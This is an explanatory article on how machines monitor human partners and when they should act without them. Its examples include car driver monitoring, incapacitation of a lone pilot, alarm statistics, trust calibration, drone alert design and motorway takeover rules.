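Manufacturers and Euro NCAP both know that drivers dislike unnecessary warnings. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires the monitoring to be on at the start of every journey and to take more than a single push of a button to turn off. But if the car both warns the driver and adjusts its assistance, the manufacturer may suppress further distraction warnings after the driver has acknowledged the first. The driver can't manually return the assistance to its normal sensitivity. Each car also undergoes an evaluation on real roads, and Euro NCAP may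 withhold or withdraw the points for a feature that causes serious problems with driver acceptance.

### Who the cameras work for

A face camera may work better for some people than for others. A system designed for wide-open eyes could wrongly classify a driver with naturally narrow eyes as drowsy. To earn any points for driver monitoring, a manufacturer must show that the system works for drivers from their late teens to 80, for both sexes, for skin types from the lightest to the darkest on the Fitzpatrick scale, and for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. It must also work in daylight and at night, and for drivers with face masks, beards or clear glasses.

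Euro NCAP accepts that some obstructions may cause a driver-monitoring system to fail, provided the system alerts the driver within ten seconds. These obstructions include dark sunglasses, hats, a long fringe over the eyes, thick eyelash make-up and a hand at the top of the steering wheel. The alert helps drivers who want the system to work, but it also shows those who don't that their sunglasses have disabled the camera.

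Requiring a system to be "functional" for all drivers doesn't require it to be equally accurate for them. A system could work for every skin type and eyelid shape and still give one group twice as many false warnings as another. Manufacturers provide the evidence in a dossier, and test laboratories check a sample of the driver states. Manufacturers must also report a true-positive rate, meaning the share of real cases that the system detects. That rate isn't enough to judge a system, because a car that warned its driver constantly would detect 100% of cases. Buyers would also need the false-alarm rate, preferably for each group of drivers.

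### One pilot in the cockpit

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot flies a large airliner during the cruise while the other rests. If the pilot at the controls becomes incapacitated, nobody is in the next seat to notice.

For many purposes, a colleague is good at detecting incapacitation. Pilots learn to suspect subtle incapacitation when another crew member fails to respond appropriately to two spoken messages, or to one if the aircraft has also departed significantly from its normal flight profile. Still, in a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, and 1.5 minutes on average. Rutten and colleagues think the small number of accidents suggests that two-person crews work well against incapacitation. The known accidents involve pilot suicide or a common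 cause that disabled both pilots, such as the oxygen shortage on the Helios Airways flight in 2005.

Rutten and colleagues surveyed European pilots to learn what a replacement would have to detect, and analysed 6,300 responses. Of the 4,161 pilots who described an identifiable type of incapacitation or impairment, 39% mentioned fatigue and 28% gastroenteritis. These figures count pilots who mentioned a problem, so they are only a rough guide to how often each problem occurs.

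The survey also asked what had made pilots doubt a colleague's fitness. The most common answer was closed eyes, with 3,369 mentions, and 2,427 pilots had noticed yawning. A camera might detect both. But 2,060 mentioned a colleague who did not respond, 1,943 mentioned inappropriate actions or reactions, and 1,042 mentioned irrational professional behaviour. To recognise an inappropriate action, a machine has to determine what the flight requires at that moment, which is again the problem of judging intent.

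European data protection law and national medical confidentiality laws may also be obstacles. Rutten and colleagues read them as prohibiting the use of a pilot's individual medical data outside medical treatment or approved research. They warn that these laws, or pilots' refusal, may prevent any monitoring of vital signs by medical devices. A system that records only switch presses avoids most of these problems but provides much less information about the pilot's health.

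After a project that included two series of simulator experiments, EASA concluded that a level of safety equal to that of two-pilot operations could not be sufficiently demonstrated based on current cockpit designs. It listed pilot incapacitation monitoring first among the areas that need work. Whether better technology could close the gap remains open. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, note that they did not have access to all the technology and procedures that manufacturers had in mind.

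### How often is an alarm right?

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when it fires, because incapacity is rare. Suppose that the person is incapacitated in 1 of every 10,000 monitored periods. The detector catches 95% of these cases and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the periods in which the person is fit. All these figures are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person is incapacitated when the alarm goes off is:

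(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.087

So about 9% of alarms are correct. A machine that took control at every alarm would usually take it from someone who was well.

The machine can improve its estimate by asking the person to respond. Assume that fit people miss 5% of prompts, that each miss is independent of the others, and that incapacitated people miss them all. For ten million monitored periods, the numbers look like this:

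| Evidence so far | Incapacitated | Fit | Probability of incapacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Alarm | 950 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Alarm and one unanswered prompt | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| Alarm and two unanswered prompts | 950 | 25 | 97% |

Two simple prompts help more here than a much better sensor easily could. Without them, reaching 97% would require cutting the detector's false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 400,000.

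Each prompt takes time, though. If the machine allows five seconds for each answer, two prompts take ten seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 280 metres. An airliner in a stable cruise usually has time for that, but a car approaching a bend may not have time for even one prompt. Euro NCAP's definition saves time by using the distraction warning as the prompt and the driver's returning gaze as the answer.

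The result also depends on how common incapacity is. Rutten and colleagues cite a rate of at most 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. If each monitored period lasts one hour and the detector performs as before, a million hours produce about 1,000 false alarms and fewer than one real case. The probability of incapacity after an alarm is therefore about 0.04%. Two unanswered prompts raise it to about 15%, and it takes four to raise it above 97%. If the system also has to detect pilots who have fallen asleep, real cases are probably much more common, which would make an alarm more likely to be correct.

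The weakest assumption is that missed prompts are independent. A fit person who misses one prompt because the loudspeaker is broken will miss the next one too. Suppose that 2% of the fit people who trigger an alarm have some lasting problem of this kind, and that chance misses make up the rest of the original 5%. After two unanswered prompts, the probability of incapacity is then about 82% instead of 97%, and further prompts can't raise it above 83%. A second channel, such as a vibrating seat, would help more than a third beep from the same loudspeaker. The pilots' rule has a similar advantage because it combines one unanswered message with an abnormal flight profile, which a broken headset wouldn't cause.

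Prompts can also clear people who are unfit. If 30% of the incapacitated people are confused but still press the button every time, 285 of the 950 whom the detector caught will answer, and the machine will dismiss their alarms. Someone who stays silent is still about 96% likely to be incapacitated, so the test looks almost as good as before. But the system now misses about a third of all incapacitated people, counting the 50 that the detector missed at the start. A prompt that requires some thought, such as reading back a number, would catch more of the confused people, but fit people would also take longer to answer and fail more often.

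### Keeping a record of the human partner

The machine can also learn from how the person has performed before. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, propose that each member of a human-machine team keep a running three-part estimate of its trust in the others.

*Capability* is whether a teammate can perform a task now. It includes availability, which is being in the right place and not busy with something else. *Predictability* is the probability that they will complete the task successfully. *Integrity* is whether they pursue the team's goals and stay within its legal and ethical limits.

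Each teammate gets a score from 0 to 3 for every task. A 3 means they can do it without help, a 2 that they can do it but not completely reliably, a 1 that they need support for part of it, and a 0 that they can't do it. The team's trust in a member rises or falls during the mission, and this can change who gets the next task. If the most capable member has a low trust rating, the next most capable may be a better choice.

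Baber and colleagues tried the idea on four simulated agents that explored a maze, collected tokens and freed one another from traps. Trust rose and fell as they intended. But the agents were software with roles and abilities the researchers assigned, so the simulation can't show whether such a score would predict how a tired commander responds to an alert.

Drone Response contains simpler parts of such a model. In the design by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, the system collects data on the operator's workload and response times, and can change the type and frequency of its alerts if responses begin to slow. It also logs each unanswered request for help.

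A record like this is useful for planning but slow to reveal an emergency. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a commander has answered 18 of the last 20 alerts, or 90%. If the commander then collapses and misses two more, the average falls only to 82%, which still suggests a dependable partner. The machine therefore needs a separate estimate of the commander's present state that weights the last few seconds much more heavily than the last few hours. The long record can still help the machine interpret a silence, because two missed alerts in a row are more alarming from someone who almost always answers than from someone who ignores every third alert.

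The answer rate also doesn't measure judgement. A commander who approves every sighting within two seconds would have perfect availability and an excellent response time, but might not be looking at the video. To score decisions, the system has to find out later which sightings were really people. It also has to allow for difficulty, since a commander who gets only the sightings the drone could not classify will make more mistakes than one who gets the easy ones. If the drone stops consulting a commander whose score has fallen, it collects no further evidence of whether the commander has recovered.

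## How can the person tell whether the machine is reliable at this moment?

The commander also has to judge how reliable the drone is. A struggling colleague often hesitates or sounds unsure, but the drone's software draws the same box around a log as around a swimmer. Unless the system gives some other sign, the commander can judge it only from past experience.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

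Suppose that 95% of the drone's sightings turn out to be people. Suppose also that nine in ten sightings come in clear weather, where 99% are right, and the rest come in mist, where only 59% are right. A commander who knows only the average will trust the drone slightly too little in clear weather and far too much in mist.

*Over-trust* is trust that exceeds trustworthiness, and *under-trust* is trust that falls short of it. This commander over-trusts the drone by 36 percentage points in mist and under-trusts it by 4 in clear weather. The two errors cancel out when weighted by the number of sightings, so a survey of the commander's average trust would not detect them.

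*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on trust in people and machines, therefore looks at more than average calibration. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and this commander's trust has none. *Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes in the machine from moment to moment. *Functional specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions. For example, a commander might trust the drone's navigation in mist but not its vision software.

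Both kinds of error have happened. Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for at least a day after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and ran aground because the crew didn't intervene. Lee and See also mention paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

An observer can't always tell from behaviour which error a person is making. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because reliance depends on more than trust. An operator may trust the automation but not have time to switch it on. A commander who approves a drone's sighting without opening the video may trust the drone greatly, or may have three other alerts waiting.

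### Complacency

People can also stop checking a machine they are supposed to monitor. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people, who flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to notice themselves.

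For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied. But when people only had to monitor the systems, they detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

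Simple over-trust is an incomplete explanation, because people whose only task was monitoring caught the failures of the same kind of automation. A long run of good performance can't be the whole cause either, because the constant condition also included automation that stayed at the low level.

Researchers have tried to measure complacency as a personal trait, using a questionnaire. Lee and See describe a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. One would expect the reverse, and Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do. A manager who chose monitors for their wary attitude would have chosen the worse group, though even the better group missed nearly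 half the failures.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of attention. When other tasks compete for a person's attention, the automated task is easy to neglect. Automation bias can then lead to errors of omission or commission. In an omission error, for example, the drone flies over a swimmer without raising an alert, and the commander is talking to the boat crew and never looks at the video. In a commission error, the drone labels a log as a swimmer and the commander diverts the boat, although the video shows a log.

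Their review found complacency in both experts and novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. This counts against any design that relies on telling the commander to stay alert or on adding a second commander to check the first.

Some of this may not be complacency, because missing a failure doesn't prove that someone checked too little. If a machine rarely fails and other tasks are urgent, a sensible person will look at it only occasionally and will miss some failures. The swimmer is in the same danger even if the commander had a good reason to look away. To show that participants divided their attention badly, an experiment would need a standard for how often they should have looked, based on how often failures occur, how much harm a miss does and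 what else needs watching.

If attention is the problem, a designer can either take competing tasks away from the commander or direct the commander's attention to the drone when a check is most worthwhile. Directing attention usually requires an alert, and alerts have their own problems. The system could also occasionally return the searching to the commander, so that it does not always run in the same way, without deliberately varying the drone's reliability.

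### What false alarms do to true ones

A commander who depends on alerts looks when one comes and does not look otherwise. False alarms discourage the commander from looking when an alert comes, and misses make it unsafe to wait for one. In alerting systems, false alarms tend to do more damage than misses.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call the neglect or underuse of automation *disuse* and write that false alarms commonly cause it. In their view, the fault is often that designers balance false alarms against misses without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

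Suppose that over many searches a drone flies over 100 people in the water and 50,000 harmless objects (the figures are invented). Its designers can choose between a strict and a sensitive setting. The commander checks most alerts in time under the strict setting, but a smaller share under the sensitive one because so many turn out to be false.

| | Strict setting | Sensitive setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
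| People detected | 90 | 98 |
| False alarms | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 47% | 9% |
| Share of alerts the commander checks in time | 95% | 70% |
| People detected and checked in time | about 86 | about 69 |

The detector finds eight more people on the sensitive setting than on the strict one, but the team finds 17 fewer, so a test of the detector alone would favour the wrong setting. To find as many people as with the strict setting, the commander would have to check at least 87% of the sensitive setting's alerts in time. At ten seconds each, checking every alert would take about half an hour on the strict setting and three hours on the sensitive one.

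The commander's reluctance to check alerts in this example is understandable, because more than nine in ten alerts under the sensitive setting are false and each check takes time from something else. Still, checking a false alarm takes only ten seconds, while ignoring a true one may lead to a death, so it would usually be right to look if nothing equally urgent is waiting.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues try to limit the burden by sorting the alerts in Drone Response. The system always displays essential alerts. Other alerts have a priority from 1 to 5 and appear only while the number on the screen is below a maximum. People or the system can change the priorities during a mission. Sorting reduces clutter, but it doesn't make any alert more accurate, and an important alert with a low priority may never appear. The sorting would help more if each alert also showed how likely it was to be right.

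### Two scores for one sighting

Drone Response's vision software gives two scores for each object it classifies as a person. The *confidence score* is the estimated probability that the classification is correct. The *reliability score* depends on noise in the image and on differences between the current conditions and the software's training images.

It may seem odd that a system can be 95% confident and unreliable at the same time. The reason lies in how many classifiers calculate confidence. They compute a raw score *z* for each category they know and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

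p(person) = exp(z_person) / [exp(z_person) + exp(z_log) + exp(z_boat)]

Suppose a clear image of a swimmer gets raw scores of 6 for person, 2 for log and 1 for boat. The formula gives "person" a probability of 97.6%. A strange shape in mist gets scores of 1, −3 and −4. Every score is five points lower, which may be a sign that nothing fits well, but the probability of "person" is still 97.6%. Only the differences between the scores matter, because the formula has to divide 100% among the software's categories, even if the shape is really a plastic dummy and the software has no category for it.

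A reliability score can reveal this by measuring something else, such as how closely the new image resembles the training images. Together, the two scores can help the commander in ways that neither can alone. The numbers and scenes below are illustrations, since Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe the scores without giving sample values.

| Confidence | Reliability | What the camera might be seeing | What the commander can conclude |
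| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | High | A swimmer in open water on a clear day | This is very probably a person |
| 55% | High | A small dark shape far away in good light | The image is ambiguous, and flying closer may settle it |
| 95% | Low | An upright shape in mist | The 95% means little, so look at the video or use another sensor |
| 55% | Low | Glare on broken water | The drone's classification is almost useless |

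Combining the scores into one number would hide the difference between the two middle rows. For example, multiplying a confidence of 95% by a reliability of 0.58 gives 55%, the same result as a confidence of 55% with perfect reliability. The commander could not tell from the result whether the drone needs a closer view of a familiar kind of scene or a different way of looking at an unfamiliar one.

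When Drone Response prompts the commander for help because a reliability score is below a learned threshold, the commander needs to see that score too. Showing only the label "person, 95%" beside the request encourages the commander to click "confirm".

High scores on both measures don't guarantee a correct sighting. If the people who labelled the training images had mistaken dummies for swimmers, a dummy would closely match those images and the software would confidently report a swimmer. The reliability score itself can also be wrong, for example if its measure of similarity ignores the feature that matters.

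### Pilots in simulated ice

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether continually updated confidence information helps people who must act quickly. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator and encountered icing. A decision aid based on a neural network helped them detect and handle the ice. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other fifteen had a continually updated display of the aid's confidence and how it had changed over time.

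Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it didn't work. Being willing to reverse matters because the recoveries from a stalled wing and a stalled tailplane are largely opposite. If the aircraft doesn't respond, a pilot who saw that the aid's confidence was low has reason to suspect the diagnosis instead of continuing with the same response.

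These pilots did more than agree with the machine. A stall is a bad outcome whatever the pilot thinks of the aid, and deference does not easily explain a greater readiness to change course. The experiment is also unusually relevant because the participants were skilled and had to fly the aircraft while using the display. But it compared two groups of 15 people, so it provides far fewer independent observations than the 840 approaches might suggest. It also shows only that displaying the aid's confidence helps when that confidence is informative. Pilots who respond more to the display would presumably do worse if it showed high confidence when the aid was wrong.

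The wording of a message can also affect how people respond to it. Lee and See cite research in which dominant users preferred computers that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred ones that used "Perhaps you should do this". People could therefore accept or reject an alert for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A number or a coloured bar avoids some of this problem, provided the commander knows what it measures.

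### Intentions

A machine can also show what it is about to do. Drone Response combines the tasks of all the active drones in one diagram, where a coloured token for each drone sits on its current task, such as "searching", "surveillance" or "victim detected". If a drone is hovering over a swimmer and its token is still on "searching", the commander can see that its software has missed the swimmer, without interpreting a probability.

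Showing the drone's next action helps even more, because the commander can compare it with what should happen. The message "Dropping flotation device in 20 seconds" is alarming when the boat is already beside the swimmer. A confidence score for the sighting would give no warning, because the drone has correctly detected a person in the water and its mistake is about the boat.

Such a view has to stay current. Cleland-Huang and colleagues point out that a static picture of the system can be out of date within seconds, or even milliseconds, while people need time to read it and decide. A commander may then plan from old data or intervene after the drone has finished. Partly for this reason, Drone Response enables and disables buttons to match what the person can do at that moment.

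A display of the machine's intentions still depends on how the machine has interpreted its surroundings. If the drone has misclassified a log as a swimmer, the display will show a sensible rescue plan. The commander needs outside information, such as the video, to see the error.

### Warnings from an independent monitor

Outside knowledge can also come from a separate program that checks the main one, ideally with its own sensor. For example, if the main program labels a shape in the ordinary camera's image as a person, the second program could use a thermal camera to check whether the shape is warm. When the two results conflict, the second program warns the commander.

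The value of such a monitor depends on how independent it is. Suppose the drone makes 1,000 classifications and gets 50 wrong. In the middle column, the monitor flags 80% of the errors and 2% of the correct classifications. In the last column, half the errors come from conditions that mislead both sensors in the same way, and the monitor can't flag any of those.

| | Independent monitor | Half the errors shared |
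| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong classifications flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Correct classifications flagged | 19 | 19 |
| Chance of an error after a warning | 68% | 51% |
| Chance of an error without a warning | 1.1% | 3.1% |

Shared errors make a warning somewhat less informative, but they do more harm when there is no warning. An unflagged classification is nearly three times as likely to be wrong as a commander would expect if he assumed the errors were independent. A commander who relies on the lack of a warning may also stop checking the video, leaving nobody to catch the errors that both sensors share.

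The monitor could also track how well the person's trust matches the machine's reliability. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada note that many studies have examined continuous displays, but few have examined how to detect or correct poor calibration. They propose a method for doing both. In a related experiment they published in 2020, people who received any of several kinds of cue calibrated their trust better than people who received none.

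On the river, the system might display a prompt to look only when it detects that the commander is approving sightings without opening the video while the reliability score is low. This fits the complacency research on attention, since a person who no longer looks at a permanent display may still notice something new. But the system can prompt the commander only if it detects that its own reliability has fallen, so no prompt appears when the drone is wrong and both its scores are high.

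### Explanations

The machine can give its reasons instead of a score. Drone Response fills in templates with an event, what the drone did in response, and why. For example, it might report that a drone identified misty weather and reduced its altitude by 8 metres because of limited visibility.

An explanation like this helps with monitoring because the commander can check part of it. If the sky is clear, a message about mist suggests a faulty sensor. By contrast, "switched to tracking mode because of high confidence in victim sighting" gives the commander almost nothing to check except the confidence itself. A useful explanation therefore contains facts the commander can compare with actual conditions, and is short enough to read in time. At four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read, as long as it took to check an alert in the earlier example.

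People can learn some of the reasons a machine may be unreliable before the mission, when they have more time. A commander who knows that developers trained the vision software mostly on clear days can expect trouble in mist without ever having seen it fail. A 2021 study by Mahmood and others offers some support for this. People who took part in mock training of a model understood the system more accurately and trusted it more.

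Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) cite that study in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, which reports a newer experiment on explanations. They asked 263 people with no medical training to choose which casualty to treat in written emergency scenarios. The participants then saw a hypothetical AI make the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case, and rated how much they trusted it. One group saw the AI's explanation at once, another had to press a button for it, and a third got no explanation.

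Participants trusted the AI more when it chose as they did, with the odds of a higher trust rating 1.87 times as great as when it chose differently. The effect of explanations was much less clear. The odds of a higher rating were 0.64 times as great without an explanation as with one behind a button, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.10). Showing the explanation at once was no better than putting it behind a button.

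Smith and colleagues' estimates don't support their conclusion that explanations helped most when the participant and the AI already agreed. Leaving out the explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 when the two disagreed and by about 0.90 (0.64 × 1.41) when they agreed, so the explanation seems to have mattered less when they agreed. The difference between these two effects was far from statistically significant, so the experiment can't settle in which case explanations help more.

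The study also cannot show whether explanations improve decisions, because it measured trust and is part of a research programme that deliberately studies dilemmas with no right answer. Agreement is a poor test of the AI here, since a person who knows nothing about triage learns little about an adviser's competence by agreeing with it. Smith and colleagues call for further experiments under time stress.

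A test of explanations would need cases with known answers, including enough that the machine gets wrong. Suppose a drone classifies 80 of 100 sightings correctly. Without explanations, the commander accepts 72 of the correct classifications and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, making 84 right decisions. With fluent explanations, the commander accepts all 80 correct ones but rejects only 3 wrong ones, making 83 right decisions. Agreement with the drone rises from 80% to 97%, and the commander would probably report more trust, but would catch 9 fewer of the drone's errors.

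## What should the system do when the person does not respond in time?

When the commander doesn't answer, hovering and flying on are both choices, so the drone's designers have to decide in advance what it will do. They can choose from five basic fallbacks, and many systems use several in sequence.

| Fallback | On the river | When it helps | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | The drone searches on as if it had seen nothing | The matter can wait | The shape was a swimmer |
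| Repeat the request | The drone sends a louder alert | The commander is fit but missed the first one | It uses up the time budget, and an absent commander misses every alert |
| Pass it to another person | The request goes to the boat crew | Someone else is free and qualified | The new person starts with no picture of the situation |
| Enter a safe state | The drone climbs clear of the boat and hovers | A safe state exists and the drone can reach it in time | The state is safe for the drone but not for the swimmer |
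| Let the machine decide | The drone acts on its own classification | The machine is competent at this decision | The machine may have asked because it wasn't |

Asking two people at once saves time, but the second person is less useful as a backup if the same fault can cut off both. Suppose the commander and a deputy each fail to answer 10% of requests. If their failures are independent, both will be silent 1% of the time. But if a shared radio link causes 4 of those 10 percentage points, both will be silent more than 4% of the time. Each may also assume that the other is handling the request.

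### Safe states and reversible actions

A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can remain for a while at low risk without anyone acting. A train has a good one because it can stop on the track, where signals will usually protect it. A car can stop too, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard. An aircraft has no safe state in the air because it will run out of fuel, so its fallback has to include a landing.

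If the machine can reach a safe state in time, it can do so without establishing why the person is silent or what they would have decided. If it can't, every course of action may do harm, and whether someone can reverse the action later matters a great deal. A drone flying to a swimmer can turn back, but it can't retrieve a flotation device it has dropped beside the boat.

Designers can often split an action into a reversible part and an irreversible one. In the first river example, the delivery took 60 seconds and had to start within 120. Suppose the flight takes 50 of those 60 seconds and the drop takes 10. If the drone sets off at once and asks for approval on the way, the commander has until second 170 to decide about the drop, 50 seconds longer than before. However, the drone stops searching in the meantime and may distract the boat crew.

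### Silence as refusal or consent

At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's automation scale, the system needs the person's approval, so it does not act if they don't respond. At level 6, the person can only veto, and the system goes ahead unless they do so in time.

Suppose the drone proposes 100 drops, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The commander never sees 20% of the proposals. When the commander does see one, they accept all the right ones and reject nine in ten of the wrong ones. (All these figures are invented.)

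| | Right drops made | Wrong drops made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence means refusal | 56 | 2.4 |
| Silence means consent | 70 | 8.4 |

The two rules differ only on the 20 proposals that the commander never saw. Treating silence as consent adds 14 correct drops and 6 wrong ones. That is probably a good trade for a flotation device, which is usually harmless when nobody needs it, but it would be a terrible one for a missile.

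Under the veto rule, silence is some evidence that a drop is right, because a commander who is watching would stop most of the wrong ones. In this example, 89% of the unvetoed proposals are right. The figure falls to 81% if the commander misses half the messages and to 70% if they miss all of them. The drone's record of unvetoed drops would therefore look best when somebody was watching, and designers could learn little from it about what happens when nobody is. A button that means "I have seen this and am still deciding" would let the drone distinguish a slow commander from an absent one.

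### The Drone Response algorithm

Cleland-Huang and colleagues give an explicit algorithm for an unanswered request. It runs as follows:

1. The drone detects an object at low reliability, raises an alert and asks a person for help.
2. If a person is available and responsive, they look at the video and select CONFIRM or REJECT.
3. The system sends the drone a confirmation or a refutation.
4. If nobody answers within the waiting period, the system sends the drone a "no response" message, logs the event as a "human failure to respond", and returns responsibility to the drone.

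The decision is modest because the drone is only choosing whether to track the object or keep searching, and it can reverse either choice later. Returning responsibility to the drone is therefore much easier to defend here than it would be for the drop.

When the commander doesn't respond in time, the drone regains the authority to decide, but its judgement is still as unreliable as when it asked. In the earlier example of a drone in mist, 59% of sightings were people. If the commander doesn't answer because the radio has failed, the chance that this sighting is a person is still 59%.

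The system can at least use the wait to learn more. It could fly lower, look from another angle or switch to a thermal camera, and then classify the object again. If it is still unsure, it should default to the choice that would do the least harm if wrong. That probably means tracking the object while another drone takes over the search. With only one drone, it might mean marking the position and coming back. When reliability is low, the system should not simply apply its usual confidence threshold.

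The algorithm also leaves open what happens to a late answer. If the commander presses REJECT two seconds after the drone has started tracking, the drone should use that answer because it still can. An old approval, such as one for a drop, should expire because the boat may have arrived since the commander looked at the screen. A refusal can usually stand until someone changes it.

"Human failure to respond" is a poor name for the log entry because it implies that the person caused the silence, when a dead radio link would leave the same trace as an inattentive commander. An entry that recorded whether the message reached the screen and whether anyone touched the controls afterwards would be more useful to people reviewing the mission.

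### How long to wait

The longest the system can wait is the time until harm minus the time the machine needs to act. If harm is 12 seconds away and the machine needs 3 seconds, the person has at most 9. If the alert and the answer together take another second to travel over the radio, the person has 8. A designer should also subtract a margin, since the 12 and the 3 are estimates.

Waiting gives the person more chance to answer, which helps if they judge better than the machine, but it also makes the machine act later, when there may be less room for error. To compare these effects, suppose the median response time is 4 seconds, with about the same spread as in the experiment with older drivers who had been reading. Suppose also that the person is right 95% of the time, the machine alone is right 70% of the time, and transmission takes no time.

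| Waiting period | People who have answered | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 0% | 70% |
| 3 s | 24% | 76% |
| 5 s | 71% | 88% |
| 7 s | 91% | 93% |
| 9 s | 98% | 94% |

Extending the wait from 7 seconds to the maximum of 9 raises the share of right decisions by only about 1.5 percentage points and leaves no spare time. If the machine then needs 4 seconds instead of 3, it will be too late whenever the person answers after second 8 or not at all, which happens in about 4.5% of cases. With a 7-second wait, it would still be in time in all of these cases. The best waiting period is therefore usually shorter than the longest possible one.

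How long the machine should wait also depends on the information it already has. If a camera shows that the driver has slumped over the wheel, waiting longer gains almost nothing. If the machine is much worse than the person at this decision, it should wait longer. If harm is 4 seconds away and the machine needs 3 seconds to act, the remaining second is too short for nearly anyone to respond, so the machine should either act without asking or have asked earlier.

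### A ten-second request on the motorway

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets numerical requirements for this kind of fallback. It covers cars that keep their lane and speed by themselves at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver may do other things but must be able to take over.

When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a takeover request with a light and a sound or vibration. Any film or game on the car's screen has to stop at once. Within 4 seconds, the request must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include a vibration or similar physical signal. The car continues to drive during the request. If the driver doesn't take over, it begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. It switches on its hazard lights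 and brakes to a standstill, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s².

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires a request early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. If the car holds 130 km/h until it brakes, the request must come at least 524 metres before the exit, and the car stops 19 seconds after the request.

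Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time of under 3 seconds, but it leaves slow drivers much less margin. By the earlier estimate, about one in a hundred older drivers who had been reading would still not have responded within that time.

Sometimes the danger is too immediate for the car to ask the driver first. If the car could avoid a collision only by braking at 5 m/s² or harder, it must make an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. It may also start the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, since it might not be fit to drive for another 10 seconds. Such a failure is a worse form of the drone's difficulty, because the car has to carry out its fallback with damaged equipment.

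A driver who faints may not trigger a request right away. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, have each shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. It then gives a warning for up to 15 seconds before it issues the takeover request. The slowest sequence that fits these limits, with the manoeuvre starting at the 10-second minimum, looks like this at 130 km/h:

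| Stage | Time | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The last signs of availability expire | 30 s | 1,083 m |
| Warning that the driver seems unavailable | 15 s | 542 m |
| Takeover request | 10 s | 361 m |
| Braking to a standstill | 9 s | 163 m |
| Total | 64 s | about 2.1 km |

A car can act sooner than this, since the system may judge the driver unavailable at any time. It must issue a request at once if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Even the full 64 seconds can be acceptable because a working system drives the car throughout, but the same delay would be disastrous in a car that relied on the driver to watch the road.

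The driver can end the manoeuvre by taking the wheel, but the car must also confirm that they are attentive, for example from their gaze, so a hand that falls onto the wheel as the driver collapses is not enough. Drivers can also take over by steering with sufficient force, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Once the car has stopped, it may not move off without manual input, and the driver can't use the system again until they restart the engine.

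The car should stop in the least risky place it can reach under the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre. That ability also makes a false activation less harmful, because a needless stop is much more dangerous in a live lane than on the shoulder.

### The rules of 2026

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company Autocrypt, describes two kinds of system in the new rules. One kind needs a *fallback user*, a person who takes over on request, and must check that the person is ready before handing over. If the fallback user is missing or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring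 itself to a safe and controlled state. The other kind has no fallback user, so the system must carry out the whole fallback itself.

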